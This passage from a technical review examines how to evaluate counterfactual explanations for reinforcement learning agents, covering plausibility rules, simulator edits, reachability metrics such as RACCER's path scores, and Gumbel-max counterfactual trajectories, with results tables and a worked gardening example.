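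Unlike the other conditions, the one about shared cells links several features. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) reports that the few classifier methods that prioritize plausibility often use only limits on single features, which cannot express such links. With these limits alone, a state with the agent and a wall both at (3,3) would pass, since all nine numbers are in range. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that an agent's environment already contains the causal rules that classifier researchers usually lack. But these rules are in the simulator's code, so a tester who wants a checklist still has to extract them by hand.

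### The bike-sharing test

Gajcin and colleagues used a rule check to compare the four methods in their library, EARL, on the simulated bike-sharing scheme. Each state has 38 features describing the five stations and shared conditions such as the weather. They trained the agent with PPO, a standard algorithm, using a reward that subtracts 100 for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike moved. From 306 states that came up during a run, they selected the 100 in which the choice of action mattered most.

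They counted a counterfactual state as plausible if every station $j$ met three conditions:

$$b_j \leq C_j, \qquad l_j \leq C_j, \qquad h_j < C_j$$

Here $C_j$ is the station's capacity, $b_j$ the number of bikes it holds, $l_j$ the number it lends out and $h_j$ its shortage of bikes. A version of GANterfactual-RL adapted from images to lists of numbers edits the features directly. The three RACCER variants try sequences of actions in the simulator and return a state that one of these sequences produces.

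| Method | Plausible states | Proximity | Features changed | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 0.5671 | 69% (about 26) | under 0.001 s |
| RACCER-HTS | 100% | 0.5567 | 31% (about 12) | 191 s |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 0.5666 | 57% (about 22) | 35 s |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 0.5596 | 59% (about 23) | 71 s |

Each method returned one counterfactual for 99% of the queries. GANterfactual-RL also needed around 16 hours of training beforehand. With about 99 counterfactuals, its long-run plausibility could be between roughly 73% and 88% from sampling error alone.

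The paper reports proximity inconsistently. Its results table marks higher values as better, which puts GANterfactual-RL first, but the text says that RACCER did slightly better than the others. RACCER-HTS has the lowest value, so the text would be right if the numbers were distances. The discrepancy matters little because the four values differ by at most 0.0104. The methods differ much more in sparsity, but even RACCER-HTS changes about 12 features, probably because a single simulator step can alter bike counts, shortages and trip requests at several stations at once.

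The documentation of the underlying simulator, MARO's *Bike Repositioning (Citi Bike)*, shows how much the three conditions leave out. Bikes move only when someone makes a trip or the agent transfers them, so the size of the fleet should stay constant. A station records a shortage only when someone requests a bike and too few are available, so shortages cannot exceed requests over the same period. With $r_j$ for the requests at station $j$ and $B$ for the size of the fleet, two further conditions would be

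$$\sum_j b_j + b_{\text{in transit}} = B, \qquad h_j \leq r_j$$

EARL's test could count a counterfactual as plausible even if it filled all five stations to capacity or showed ten missing bikes where nobody had requested a bike. Capacity is also one of the features, so if the check reads capacity from the edited state, a generator can also pass by increasing a station's capacity.

Conditions can also be too strict. For example, MARO describes no limit that keeps a shortage below a station's capacity, so if 40 people ask for bikes at an empty station with 30 docks, the shortage is presumably 40. A tester can find such mistakes by checking the conditions against recorded states, since any real state that fails a condition proves that condition wrong. The same test cannot reveal a missing condition, because real states satisfy the unwritten rules too. Here the missing conditions seem more serious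 than the overly strict ones, so the simulator could probably produce fewer than 82% of GANterfactual-RL's states.

### Perfect scores by construction

Gajcin and colleagues say the RACCER variants' 100% score is expected because these methods search only among states of the environment. A method that picked simulator states at random would also score 100%. The result therefore confirms that the conditions fit the simulator, but it is weak evidence of how well RACCER chooses among legal states.

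*PACE* (2026), which presents a counterfactual method for classifiers, shows the same effect. The method scored a perfect 1.0 for plausibility because the same written constraints limited the search and defined the score. Competing methods also scored 1.0 when they searched the same permitted set. A measure that did not use the constraints was more informative. The average distance to the five nearest training examples was 0.354 for PACE and 0.944 for an unconstrained search. The test covered only one dataset.

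GANterfactual-RL could reach 100% in the same way if a filter discarded its illegal states, and Gajcin and colleagues recommend careful filtering. Its coverage would then fall from 99% to about 81%, so a fair comparison would report the share of all queries for which a method returns a legal counterfactual. That share is about 81% for GANterfactual-RL and 99% for each RACCER variant.

In simple games, even unrestricted edits rarely break a written rule. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested S-GEN, a genetic algorithm that edits features without using the simulator. It produces semifactuals, altered states that leave the agent's decision unchanged. Between 98 and 100% of its states passed the rule check in two grid games and a motorway task. In a more complex farming task, 83% passed when S-GEN returned one state per query, but only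 about 40% passed when it had to return three or five different states.

S-GEN often made its farming states differ by changing the day of the year. The day runs from 1 to 365, so changing it produces a large numerical difference without necessarily telling the user anything new. If the only rule for the day were that it fall in this range, the edit would pass even if the crop and weather belonged to another season.

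### Edits made in the simulator's own variables

A tester can edit the game's internal record instead of the pixels, so that the game itself draws the result. With $g$ for the record, $F$ for the rendering function and $\delta$ for a change to the pixels, the two kinds of edit are

$$\text{pixel edit: } F(g) + \delta, \qquad \text{simulator edit: } F(g')$$

Atrey and colleagues used simulator edits to test saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used these maps as evidence, only three of which had additional or more direct experimental support. One of their tests used Amidar, a game in which the player travels along every segment of a track while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player, possibly because the agent had memorised a route and used the score to track its progress.

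To test this, they changed the score in four ways while the agent played: resetting it to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it at one value, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They ran each version 50 times and compared the first 1,000 steps with normal play. All four changes altered the reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. The highlighting stayed almost the same, and differences in highlighting were at most weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27) with differences in reward. The agent's play depended on the displayed score, but the maps did not show when changing the score would harm it.

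Every frame in this experiment correctly drew the game's record, but a score that counts down from 3,000 cannot occur in Amidar, where points only accumulate. A correctly drawn frame can therefore come from an impossible record. Many games also store one fact in several places, and an edit can change only one of them. *HackAtari* reports that Pong keeps the position of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells. When one cell was changed, the game ignored the new value and overwrote it at the next step, while changing the other moved the paddle. A tester can catch this problem by running the game for one step and checking whether the edit is still there.

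Editing the simulator also leaves earlier frames unchanged, so an agent that receives four frames would see three from before the edit and one from after it. If the edit moves the ball in Pong, the ball appears to jump, and the network may respond to the apparent speed instead of the new position. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this in Amidar by making every change before play began. That works for testing an agent from a new starting position, but not for explaining an action in the middle of a game. Running the game for a few steps after the edit would fill the four frames with consistent images, but other objects would move in the meantime. Agents with a memory are even harder to handle, and Atrey and colleagues say their method would not work well for repeated edits on such agents.

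### Looking real, being legal and being able to occur

Papers often use "plausible" or "realistic" for three different claims about a state. A state looks real if a viewer or a learned model cannot tell it from recorded states. It is legal if it obeys the rules for what a state may contain. It can occur if some sequence of play from a permitted start leads to it.

Witty and colleagues give the last two claims a formal basis. They take $S$ to be the set of states for which the game defines what each action does next. Within it, $S_{\text{reachable}}$ contains the states that at least one policy would visit with a probability above a small threshold, and $S_{\text{on}}$ contains those that the agent's own policy would visit:

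$$S_{\text{on}} \subseteq S_{\text{reachable}} \subseteq S$$

The simplest example is a grid on which the agent must move right at every step, either straight or diagonally. It can never reach the upper left corner from its fixed start, but the corner is still a valid state, and an agent placed there could reach the goal.

| Edited state | Looks real | Legal | Can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest with the submarine drawn twice | no | no | no |
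| Bike scheme with more bikes than the fleet | yes | no, but it can pass EARL's three conditions | no |
| Amidar at the start, with one segment already filled | yes | yes | no |
| Candidate C, with the dragon at (1,5) | yes | yes | only if an episode can start that way |
| Candidate B, if this agent never goes to (4,3) | to a viewer, but perhaps not to a model of the agent's play | yes | yes |

The gap between legal and possible states can be large. In the two grid games where nearly all of S-GEN's states passed the rule check, Gajcin found a sequence of actions from the query to the edited state in fewer than 5% of cases. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the search was also a genetic algorithm and may have missed some sequences, and because a state that can't be reached from one query may still arise in another episode. Semifactuals are also meant to lie far from the query,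 so closer edits might be reachable more often.

How to interpret a change of action depends partly on whether the state can occur. In Amidar, Witty and colleagues filled in a single segment before the start, which left the agent with slightly less to do, yet its reward fell by a factor of about ten. When they filled one to four segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a segment. Agents trained on the altered starts earned 77% and 90% as much as the original agent did in the normal game, so the starts were not too hard. But the original agent's network represented these states very differently from its training states.

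A counterfactual built from such a state might show a user that the agent would have stood still if one more segment had been filled. This explanation would be valid, close to the query and legal, but it would mislead a user who wanted to know when the agent stands still in normal play, because the agent is probably reacting to the unfamiliar input rather than to the segment's role in the game.

An impossible state can be as useful as a possible one to a developer looking for weaknesses. *HackAtari* includes a version of Pong in which the opponent, unlike the original, stands still after returning the ball. Agents trained on the original game fell from an average score of 16.0 to −12.6 in this version, while agents trained on the new version scored 18.1. The test confirmed that the original agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Normal play had hidden this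 fault because the paddle and ball usually move together.

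## Reachability: whether the agent could get to the edited state

Reachability metrics measure whether the agent can get from the query state to the counterfactual state, in how many actions, and how reliably. A legal state may still be unreachable. On the grid, candidate C is legal, but it moves the dragon, which never moves during play, so no sequence of actions leads there from the query state. The agent can reach candidate B, on the far side of the wall, but it needs five moves, even though the edit changes only one of the nine numbers.

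Distance in features and distance in actions often rank states differently, because features describe the present situation and not how it came about. Gajcin gives the example of a farmer who asks why a system predicts a low tomato yield. A state with beans in the field differs in only one feature, but the farmer chose the crop at the start of the season. A state in which the tomatoes got more water yesterday is much closer in time. Similarly, in the grid, if the agent goes RIGHT and chops down the wall, it stands at (2,3) with a clear shot. This state (E) has the same L1 distance from the query as candidate B, but it is two actions away instead of five.

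Chance can also make a similar state harder to reach. Frozen Lake is a grid game in which the agent has to reach a goal and some squares are icy. In Gajcin's version, a move from an icy square succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Two neighbouring squares differ in only one coordinate, but an agent on ice needs two attempts on average to move between them.

### Path length, path fidelity and stochastic certainty

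Gajcin and Dusparic designed RACCER to search for paths instead of edits. It starts a simulation in the query state $s_0$, tries sequences of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and offers one of the resulting states as the counterfactual. Three quantities score each path, and lower is better for all of them:

$$
\ell_{\text{len}} = \frac{n}{n_{\max}}, \qquad
\ell_{\text{fid}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid s_{i-1}), \qquad
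\ell_{\text{cert}} = 1 - P\bigl[\pi(s_n) = a'\bigr]
$$

Path length is the number of actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, presumably by dividing by the limit of 20 actions. Path fidelity is the probability that the agent itself would choose every action on the path. Stochastic certainty is the probability that the agent still takes the target action after the path has been carried out in a random environment. The search minimises a weighted sum:

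$$
L = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{len}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{fid}} + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{cert}}
$$

Path fidelity is meant to keep explanations typical of the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an agent that has to pick up a red or a blue key and then open a door. One possible explanation is that the agent would have gone to the door if it had already collected the red key. This may be true even if the agent always prefers the blue key, but it would then mislead the user about how the agent plays.

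To get the probabilities, RACCER passes the agent's Q-values through a softmax function:

$$
p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}
$$

Someone who can see only the agent's chosen actions cannot compute path fidelity, so RACCER depends more on the agent's design than its description as "fully model-agnostic" suggests. The softmax values are also not the probabilities with which the agent acts. An agent trained on Q-values normally always takes the action with the highest value, while the softmax gives every action some probability, which depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten would leave the best action unchanged but make the softmax favour it more strongly.

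RACCER estimates stochastic certainty by replaying the same actions from the query state ten times and counting how often the agent then chooses the target action. Ten replays give only a rough estimate. If a path's true success rate is 80%, it has about a one in eight chance of succeeding in six or fewer replays, and about a one in nine chance of succeeding in all ten. A search that picks the best of many such estimates will tend to pick one that is too high, so the chosen path needs a new set of replays before its certainty is reported.

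The replays also don't let the agent react. If a tree grows in its way on the grid, the replay continues with the planned moves and the agent ends up in the wrong place, whereas an agent free to choose its moves would go around the tree or chop it down. The score therefore measures the reliability of a fixed list of actions, which may be lower than the agent's own chance of reaching a similar state.

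### Why the product penalises long paths

Because the step probabilities are multiplied, longer paths tend to have lower joint probabilities. Five steps that the agent would each take with probability 0.8 have a joint probability of $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, while two steps at 0.6 have 0.36. The shorter path therefore scores better, although each of its steps is less typical of the agent. The loss already has a term for length, so it penalizes length twice.

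On the grid, this can defeat the purpose of path fidelity. For example, the path to state E takes two actions and goes through the wall, while the path to candidate B takes five moves and goes around it. The table uses weights of 1, a limit of 20 actions, and the exact undiscounted Q-values for a game in which nothing grows. Only the certainty column assumes that each empty cell in the grid's middle column has a 20% chance of filling up after every step.

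| Path | Length term | Path probability | Chance of SHOOT at the end | Loss $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGHT, CHOP | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| UP, RIGHT, RIGHT, RIGHT, DOWN | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 1.60 |

Going around the wall is optimal, and this agent never chops it down because doing so carries a 5-point penalty. But the softmax gives the path through the wall twice the probability of the path around it, because even the best moves get only 24 to 45% each and the longer path multiplies five of these probabilities. RACCER would prefer the path through the wall on all three terms.

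Taking the $n$-th root of the product gives the typical probability per step, which is 0.35 for the path around the wall and 0.10 for the path through it. This ranks the two paths correctly on fidelity, but the path through the wall still has the lower total loss, at 1.20 against 1.26, because it is shorter and more reliable. Using the agent's actual choices corrects the total too. If the agent always takes this route around the wall, that path has probability 1 and the other 0, so the losses become 0.61 and 1.30.

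In the 2025 thesis, Gajcin replaced the product with a score described as an average probability. However, the printed formula divides the sum of the step probabilities by the number of simulated runs, not by the number of steps. For five steps at 0.8 it gives 4, but the score is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. If the intended formula also divides by the number of steps, the thesis's results are poor. The best average in Frozen Lake was 0.16, which is less than the 0.2 that each of the agent's five actions would have if all were equally likely.

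### The tree search and the final filter

RACCER grows a tree whose root is the query state. Each branch is an action, and each node is a state that the simulation reached. One round of the search has four steps:

1. Starting from the root, follow the most promising branches until the search reaches a node that it has not yet expanded.
2. Try every available action from that node. Where chance affects the result, sample several of the possible next states.
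3. Compute the loss $L$ for each new state, including the ten replays.
4. Pass the results back up the tree, so that each branch carries the average value of the states below it.

The rule for choosing a branch, known as UCT, balances branches that have done well against branches that the search has rarely tried:

$$
a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \left\{ Q(n,a) + C \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}} \right\}
$$

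$Q(n,a)$ is the average value below the branch for action $a$ at node $n$, not the agent's own Q-value. $N(n)$ counts visits to the node, $N(n,a)$ counts how often the search chose that branch, and $C$ sets how much weight rarely tried branches get.

After 300 rounds, RACCER discards every state in which the agent does not take the target action and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss, or nothing if no state remains. The limit of 20 actions matters less than the number of rounds. With six actions to choose from and no randomness, 259 rounds are enough to try every sequence of up to four actions, so 300 rounds can explore only a tiny fraction of the longer sequences. Randomness adds more states, which reduces coverage further.

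Reimplementing RACCER requires correcting some signs. In the preprint, Gajcin and Dusparic define stochastic certainty as 1 minus the probability of success but estimate it as the share of successful replays, so the estimate rises when the defined quantity falls. The AAMAS 2024 version corrects the estimate. Both versions, however, list all three weights as −1 while choosing the state with the lowest loss. Taken literally, this would select the longest, least typical and least reliable paths, but the reported paths are short, so the experiments can't have used the weights this way.

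The weights of −1 make sense for the UCT rule, which selects the highest value, so the code may treat the loss as a score to maximise throughout. Gajcin's thesis lists weights of +1, which fit the final choice of the lowest loss, but the values in the UCT rule then need a minus sign.

### Results in two small games

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on 500 queries in Stochastic GridWorld, the running example's game, and 400 in Frozen Lake. They used both methods to explain a fully trained agent and an undertrained one, which had a tenth of the training time. Lower values are better in the last three columns.

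| Game and agent | Method | Coverage | Realistic | Validity | Path length | Path fidelity loss | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, trained | GANterfactual-RL | 100% | 76% | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| | RACCER | 75.4% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| GridWorld, undertrained | GANterfactual-RL | 100% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | RACCER | 77.6% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
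| Frozen Lake, trained | GANterfactual-RL | 100% | 100% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | RACCER | 80.75% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Frozen Lake, undertrained | GANterfactual-RL | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | RACCER | 43.5% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.07 |

RACCER's validity is 1.00 because its filter never returns an invalid state. The share of all queries that received a valid state is a fairer measure. For the trained agent in GridWorld, this share is 75% for RACCER and 58% for GANterfactual-RL. RACCER also leads in the other three tests, by 78% to 55%, 81% to 46% and 44% to 20%, but its advantage is smaller than the difference in the validity column.

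GANterfactual-RL produces a state without a path to it, so Gajcin and Dusparic searched for a path in a tree of up to 20 actions. If they didn't find the state, they gave it the worst score, 1, on all three metrics. GANterfactual-RL's scores of 0.98 to 1.00 in the last three columns therefore mostly repeat one finding, that the search found almost none of its states. If the paths it did find in GridWorld were as short as RACCER's, the search found about 2% of the states for the trained agent.

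A failed search also doesn't prove that no path exists. Six actions allow about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ sequences of length 20, far too many to try, and in a random game the replay has to reproduce every tree and wall exactly. Even so, all of GANterfactual-RL's states in Frozen Lake obeyed the rules while the search found practically none of them, which supports the distinction between legal and reachable states.

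More surprisingly, RACCER also made smaller edits. It changed 11% of the features in GridWorld and 14% in Frozen Lake, while GANterfactual-RL changed 19% and 61% for the trained agents. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that GANterfactual-RL is at a disadvantage because it was built for images. RACCER's short paths probably also help, since a few actions on a small grid can't change much. Its average path in GridWorld had between two and three actions, assuming the reported values are scaled by the 20-action limit. RACCER's averages also leave out the queries for which it found no counterfactual, and those may have needed larger changes.

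### Queries without an answer

RACCER failed on 123 of the 500 queries for the trained GridWorld agent. Gajcin and Dusparic judged that in 80 of these, a well-trained agent would never take the target action. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, the agent never needs to go LEFT. That leaves 43 failures, or 8.6% of all queries, where an answer was possible. In Frozen Lake, 72 of the 77 failures had no possible answer. The other 5 are 1.25% of the 400 queries, not the 0.0125% printed in the paper. RACCER therefore answered about 90% of the answerable queries in GridWorld and 98% in Frozen Lake.

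Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that RACCER performs comparably for undertrained agents, but its coverage in Frozen Lake fell by almost half, to 43.5%. They had expected GANterfactual-RL to struggle with these agents because it learns from states grouped by the agent's chosen action, and erratic choices make the groups less distinct. The method's validity did fall in Frozen Lake, as did its share of realistic states in GridWorld.

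Gajcin's later measurements only partly agree. In the thesis, every method had to discard its invalid states, so the coverage figures are directly comparable.

| Game and agent | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER's tree search |
|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, trained | 18% | 85% |
| GridWorld, undertrained | 22% | 87% |
| Frozen Lake, trained | 69% | 80% |
| Frozen Lake, undertrained | 20% | 88% |

The drop in RACCER's coverage for the undertrained Frozen Lake agent did not recur. GANterfactual-RL again did much worse with that agent, but in GridWorld it did slightly better with the undertrained agent than with the trained one, and its share of realistic states rose from 32% to 54%. Gajcin therefore withdrew the general claim that GANterfactual-RL is unsuited to undertrained agents. The method's low coverage in GridWorld also shows how much these results depend on the set-up. In the 2024 test, 58% of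 its states for the trained agent were valid, but in the thesis it found a valid state for only 18% of queries.

### Searching the past as well as the future

RACCER's tree search runs only forwards from the query state, but a counterfactual can also concern the past. A rejected applicant might be told "if you earn more, your next application will succeed" or "if you had earned more, this one would have succeeded". *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) makes the same distinction for "even if" explanations, in which the outcome stays the same. For example, a farmer might learn that more rain in past weeks would not have made the fruit heavier, or that more watering in the coming days will not make it heavier.

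The thesis adds two methods for counterfactuals. RACCER-Advance starts from the query state and looks at possible futures. RACCER-Rewind goes back five steps and looks for a different present, which could have come about through other actions or other chance events. Its distance measure counts actions from the first one that differs from what the agent actually did:

$$
\text{TD} = k - j + 1, \qquad j = \min\{\, i : a'_i \neq a_i \,\}
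$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the agent's last $k$ actions and $a'_1, \dots, a'_k$ are the alternatives. If only the last action differs, the distance is 1.

In the grid, searching from a past state can work better than searching forward. Suppose the wall at (3,3) appeared two steps ago. Rewind can repeat the agent's actions exactly, and in some runs the wall will not appear. The agent then stands at (1,3) with a clear shot. This is candidate A, the natural answer to the observer's question. A forward search can reach this state only after the agent has gone to the wall, chopped it down and come back. The distance formula doesn't cover the rewind case, because no action differs. Gajcin remarks that a distance of zero would mean the state had not changed, but in a random environment the same actions can lead to different states.

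Both methods use the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II. It keeps a population of 24 action sequences, and over 25 generations it combines and mutates them, runs each one ten times, and favours those with better scores. The metrics need no weights because the algorithm returns every valid state unless another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A user can therefore receive several explanations, such as a nearby state that is hard to reach reliably and a more distant one that is easy.

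The next table gives the results for trained agents. No method searched more than five actions ahead or back. The best possible certainty is 1.

| Game | Method | Coverage | Average actions | Certainty | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Tree search | 80% | 1.9 | 0.50 | 27 s |
| | Rewind | 71% | 2.3 | 0.62 | 3 s |
| | Advance | 81% | 3.1 | 0.59 | 3 s |
| GridWorld | Tree search | 85% | 1.9 | 0.58 | 44 s |
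| | Rewind | 74% | 2.4 | 0.51 | 7 s |
| | Advance | 80% | 2.1 | 0.55 | 6 s |
| Motorway | Rewind | 100% | 1.1 | 0.80 | 452 s |
| | Advance | 100% | 1.5 | 0.81 | 497 s |
| Farm | Rewind | 35% | 2.0 | 0.25 | 84 s |
| | Advance | 32% | 3.2 | 0.28 | 99 s |

The new methods were about seven times faster than the tree search in the two small games. In the motorway and farm tasks, the tree search would have needed around an hour per counterfactual, so Gajcin did not run it. Simulation takes up most of the running time, which is why a motorway full of other cars takes so long.

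Certainty was much lower in the thesis than in 2024, falling from 0.82 to 0.58 in GridWorld and from 0.92 to 0.50 in Frozen Lake. The 2024 figures are converted from the uncertainties reported for the tree search, 0.18 and 0.08. On the farm, where the weather is random, the agent took the target action in only about a quarter of the replays, so a user who treated such a state as advice would usually not get the result they wanted.

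Gajcin suspects that coverage was low on the farm because the farm has more actions than GridWorld. But it has only one more, seven against six, so the number alone can hardly explain the difference. Six of the farm's actions are amounts of water from 0 to 5 litres, and the trained agent may never use some of them.

The bike-sharing scheme was much harder, with about 250 possible actions. Every state that Rewind and Advance found was the full five actions away, and the average certainty was 0.00. The zero is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, which keeps only states in which the agent took the required action during a simulated run. It may come from separate test runs or from a default score. Either way, these paths don't reliably lead to the required action.

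### Five requirements in place of distance

Behind these methods is a list of five requirements that Gajcin proposes for counterfactuals about agents.

| Requirement | Meaning | How RACCER handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The agent takes the target action | Filter |
| Reachability | Actions connect the state to the query or to the agent's recent past | The search only follows actions |
| Recency | Few actions separate the two | Path length |
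| Plausibility | The agent's own policy could lead there | Path fidelity |
| Certainty of outcome | The result holds up under chance events | Stochastic certainty |

Plausibility is narrower here than in most of the literature, because an ordinary state counts as implausible if this particular agent would not reach it. The recency criterion comes from psychological research, which found that people imagining how things could have gone differently tend to change the most recent events. For example, a medical system should not explain a treatment by conditions ten years ago if a change last week would have made the same difference.

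The list omits proximity and sparsity because Gajcin considers them misleading for agents. It also omits actionability, the requirement that a counterfactual change only what someone can control. In a farming task, a warmer day might lead the agent to use less water, and a user can learn from that even though nobody can change the weather.

### What a reachable state may fail to explain

If a path had perfect scores for fidelity and certainty, the counterfactual would be a state that the agent was going to enter anyway. On the grid, the observer would learn from such an explanation that the agent will shoot once it has walked around the wall. This forecast is correct and may reassure someone who thought the agent was lost. But it is weak evidence that the wall caused the detour, because by then the agent has also moved right up to the dragon.

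Gajcin prefers paths made up of actions the agent would choose, because other actions can show how to correct its behaviour but don't explain it. For example, if an autonomous car crashes, a user might learn that a lower speed would have prevented the crash. According to Gajcin, this is information about the rules of driving and doesn't explain why this agent kept its speed up.

The argument works for explanations of how an event could have been avoided, but is less convincing for explanations of a single action. If the policy has no memory, its action depends only on the current state. The agent shoots in candidate A whether the wall never grew, somebody removed it in the simulator, or the agent chopped it down itself. An unlikely path makes the state less typical of the agent's play, but the statement about what the agent would do there is still true.

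Requiring a path also excludes counterfactuals that change features the agent cannot influence. No sequence of actions moves the dragon, so a path search within one episode can never show that the agent's choice depends on the dragon's position, but candidate C does. For the same reason, RACCER could not produce the CoinRun level with the moved coin.

A related problem is that a search along the agent's own paths finds nothing for actions the agent never takes. A developer who asks when a car would brake hard needs an answer most if the car never does so in normal traffic. An empty result could mean that the agent would not brake hard in any state, that it would do so only in states it avoids, or that the search stopped too early. Reporting the number and length of the paths tried would at least show how thorough the search was. The developer could then test the second possibility directly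 by putting a pedestrian in front of the car in the simulator.

### Which purposes need a path

Reachability matters most when someone intends to act on the explanation. If a warehouse robot is stuck, an operator may want the shortest way to bring it to a state from which it can continue by itself. Path length and stochastic certainty are the right measures for this, since a long or unreliable path wastes time. Path fidelity is unsuitable here because the operator will choose the actions, and the robot's own policy has already failed.

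Path fidelity matters more to someone who wants to predict how the agent behaves in normal operation, because it favours situations the agent is likely to meet. For this purpose, the probabilities have to match how the agent acts, and those from a softmax over Q-values may not.

None of the three is needed to find out what a policy responds to. A tester can remove the wall, move the dragon or shift the coin in the simulator, and check the agent's action in each case. Recording whether a path to each edited state exists is still useful, because an agent may behave strangely in unfamiliar states, but states without a path should not be excluded. An operator seeking advice needs the actions themselves and a measure of how well they work, and the final state may not matter much.

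## Scoring changed action sequences instead of changed states

An explanation can also keep the starting state and change the actions the agent took from there. On the grid, an observer might ask what would have happened if the agent had gone RIGHT, chopped through the wall and shot. The return would have been lower than for walking around the wall, which shows that the detour was the better plan. After a failure, such as a car crash, a more useful comparison is with a sequence of actions that would have avoided the failure.

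The counterfactual is now a trajectory, a series of states and actions, and the usual metrics measure different things.

| Metric | Changed state | Changed action sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The agent takes the target action | The outcome is different, usually better |
| Proximity | Total size of the edit to the state | Total size of the changes to the actions |
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Number of actions changed |
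| Plausibility | The state looks real, is legal or can occur | The new path obeys the environment's dynamics and keeps the random events that actually occurred |

RACCER's action paths lead to a state where the agent itself takes the target action, but a changed action sequence can be valid regardless of what the agent would do under its policy.

### Keeping the random events fixed

Suppose an agent's car crashes when another driver swerves. One question is whether braking earlier would have prevented this crash, given that the other driver swerved. Another is how often braking earlier prevents crashes in similar traffic. The difference is clear if all the randomness at step $t$ goes into one variable, $U_t$:

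$$S_{t+1} = g(S_t, A_t, U_t)$$

The question about this crash keeps the values of $U_t$ that occurred, and the question about similar traffic draws new ones.

In a simulator, an explainer can often record the random numbers and reuse them. But if the program takes all its random numbers from one list and the changed action leads to one fewer draw, every later event gets a different number. Giving each source of randomness its own list avoids this.

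Nobody can replay a real patient's treatment, so the explainer has to infer $U_t$ from what happened. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best outcome that at most $k$ changed actions could have produced:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s'_t, a'_t)\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{1}[a'_t \neq a_t] \leq k$$

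Here $a_t$ are the observed actions, $a'_t$ the changed actions, $s'_t$ the resulting states and $R$ the reward. The solution is a policy $\pi$ that picks each action based on the current state and the number of changes already made. The expectation is needed because the record only partly determines the random events.

To infer these events, they assume a Gumbel-max causal model:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s} \bigl\{ \log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + U_{t,s} \bigr\}$$

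Each possible next state gets a score, the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score becomes the next state. With this distribution, each state is selected with exactly its given probability. Once the next state is known, one can sample random numbers that would have produced it and reuse them to find which state would have followed a different action. Tsirtsis and colleagues draw 1,000 samples for each step.

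The model has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a changed action can replace the observed next state with another only if it increases the other state's probability relative to the observed state's.

### A three-step example

A plant can be healthy or wilted, and each week a gardener gives it a little water or a lot. The table shows the plant's chance of being healthy a week later.

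| Plant now | A little water | A lot of water |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 60% | 90% |
| Wilted | 20% | 60% |

The plant starts healthy and gets a little water each week for three weeks. It is healthy after week 1 but wilted after weeks 2 and 3. What would have happened if the gardener had watered it more?

With only two possible next states, the Gumbel-max model reduces to one random number $u$ per week, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The plant is healthy next week if $u$ is below its chance in the table. What happened therefore narrows each $u$: it was below 0.6 in week 1, above 0.6 in week 2 and above 0.2 in week 3. For a wilted plant that gets a lot of water in week 3, the chance of recovery is

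$$\frac{0.6 - 0.2}{1 - 0.2} = 0.5$$

The same calculation gives the other chances. A dash marks cases that cannot arise.

| Week | Healthy, a little | Healthy, a lot | Wilted, a little | Wilted, a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| 2 | 0% | 75% | – | – |
| 3 | 50% | 87.5% | 0% | 50% |

Tsirtsis and colleagues find the best changes by dynamic programming, which solves the last step first and works backwards. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the best expected outcome from state $s$ with $r$ steps and $c$ changes left:

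$$h(s,r,c) = \max \begin{cases} R(s,a_{T-r}) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s, a_{T-r})\, h(s', r-1, c) \\[4pt] \max_{a \neq a_{T-r}} \bigl[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s', r-1, c-1) \bigr] \end{cases}$$

The top line is for keeping the observed action, and the bottom line is for changing it, which uses one of the allowed changes. $P_\tau$ denotes the probabilities in the second table. The only reward in this example is 1 for a plant that is healthy at the end, so $h$ is the probability that the plant ends up healthy.

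- **Week 3.** With one change left, a healthy plant ends healthy with probability 0.875 and a wilted one with probability 0.5. With no changes left, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.
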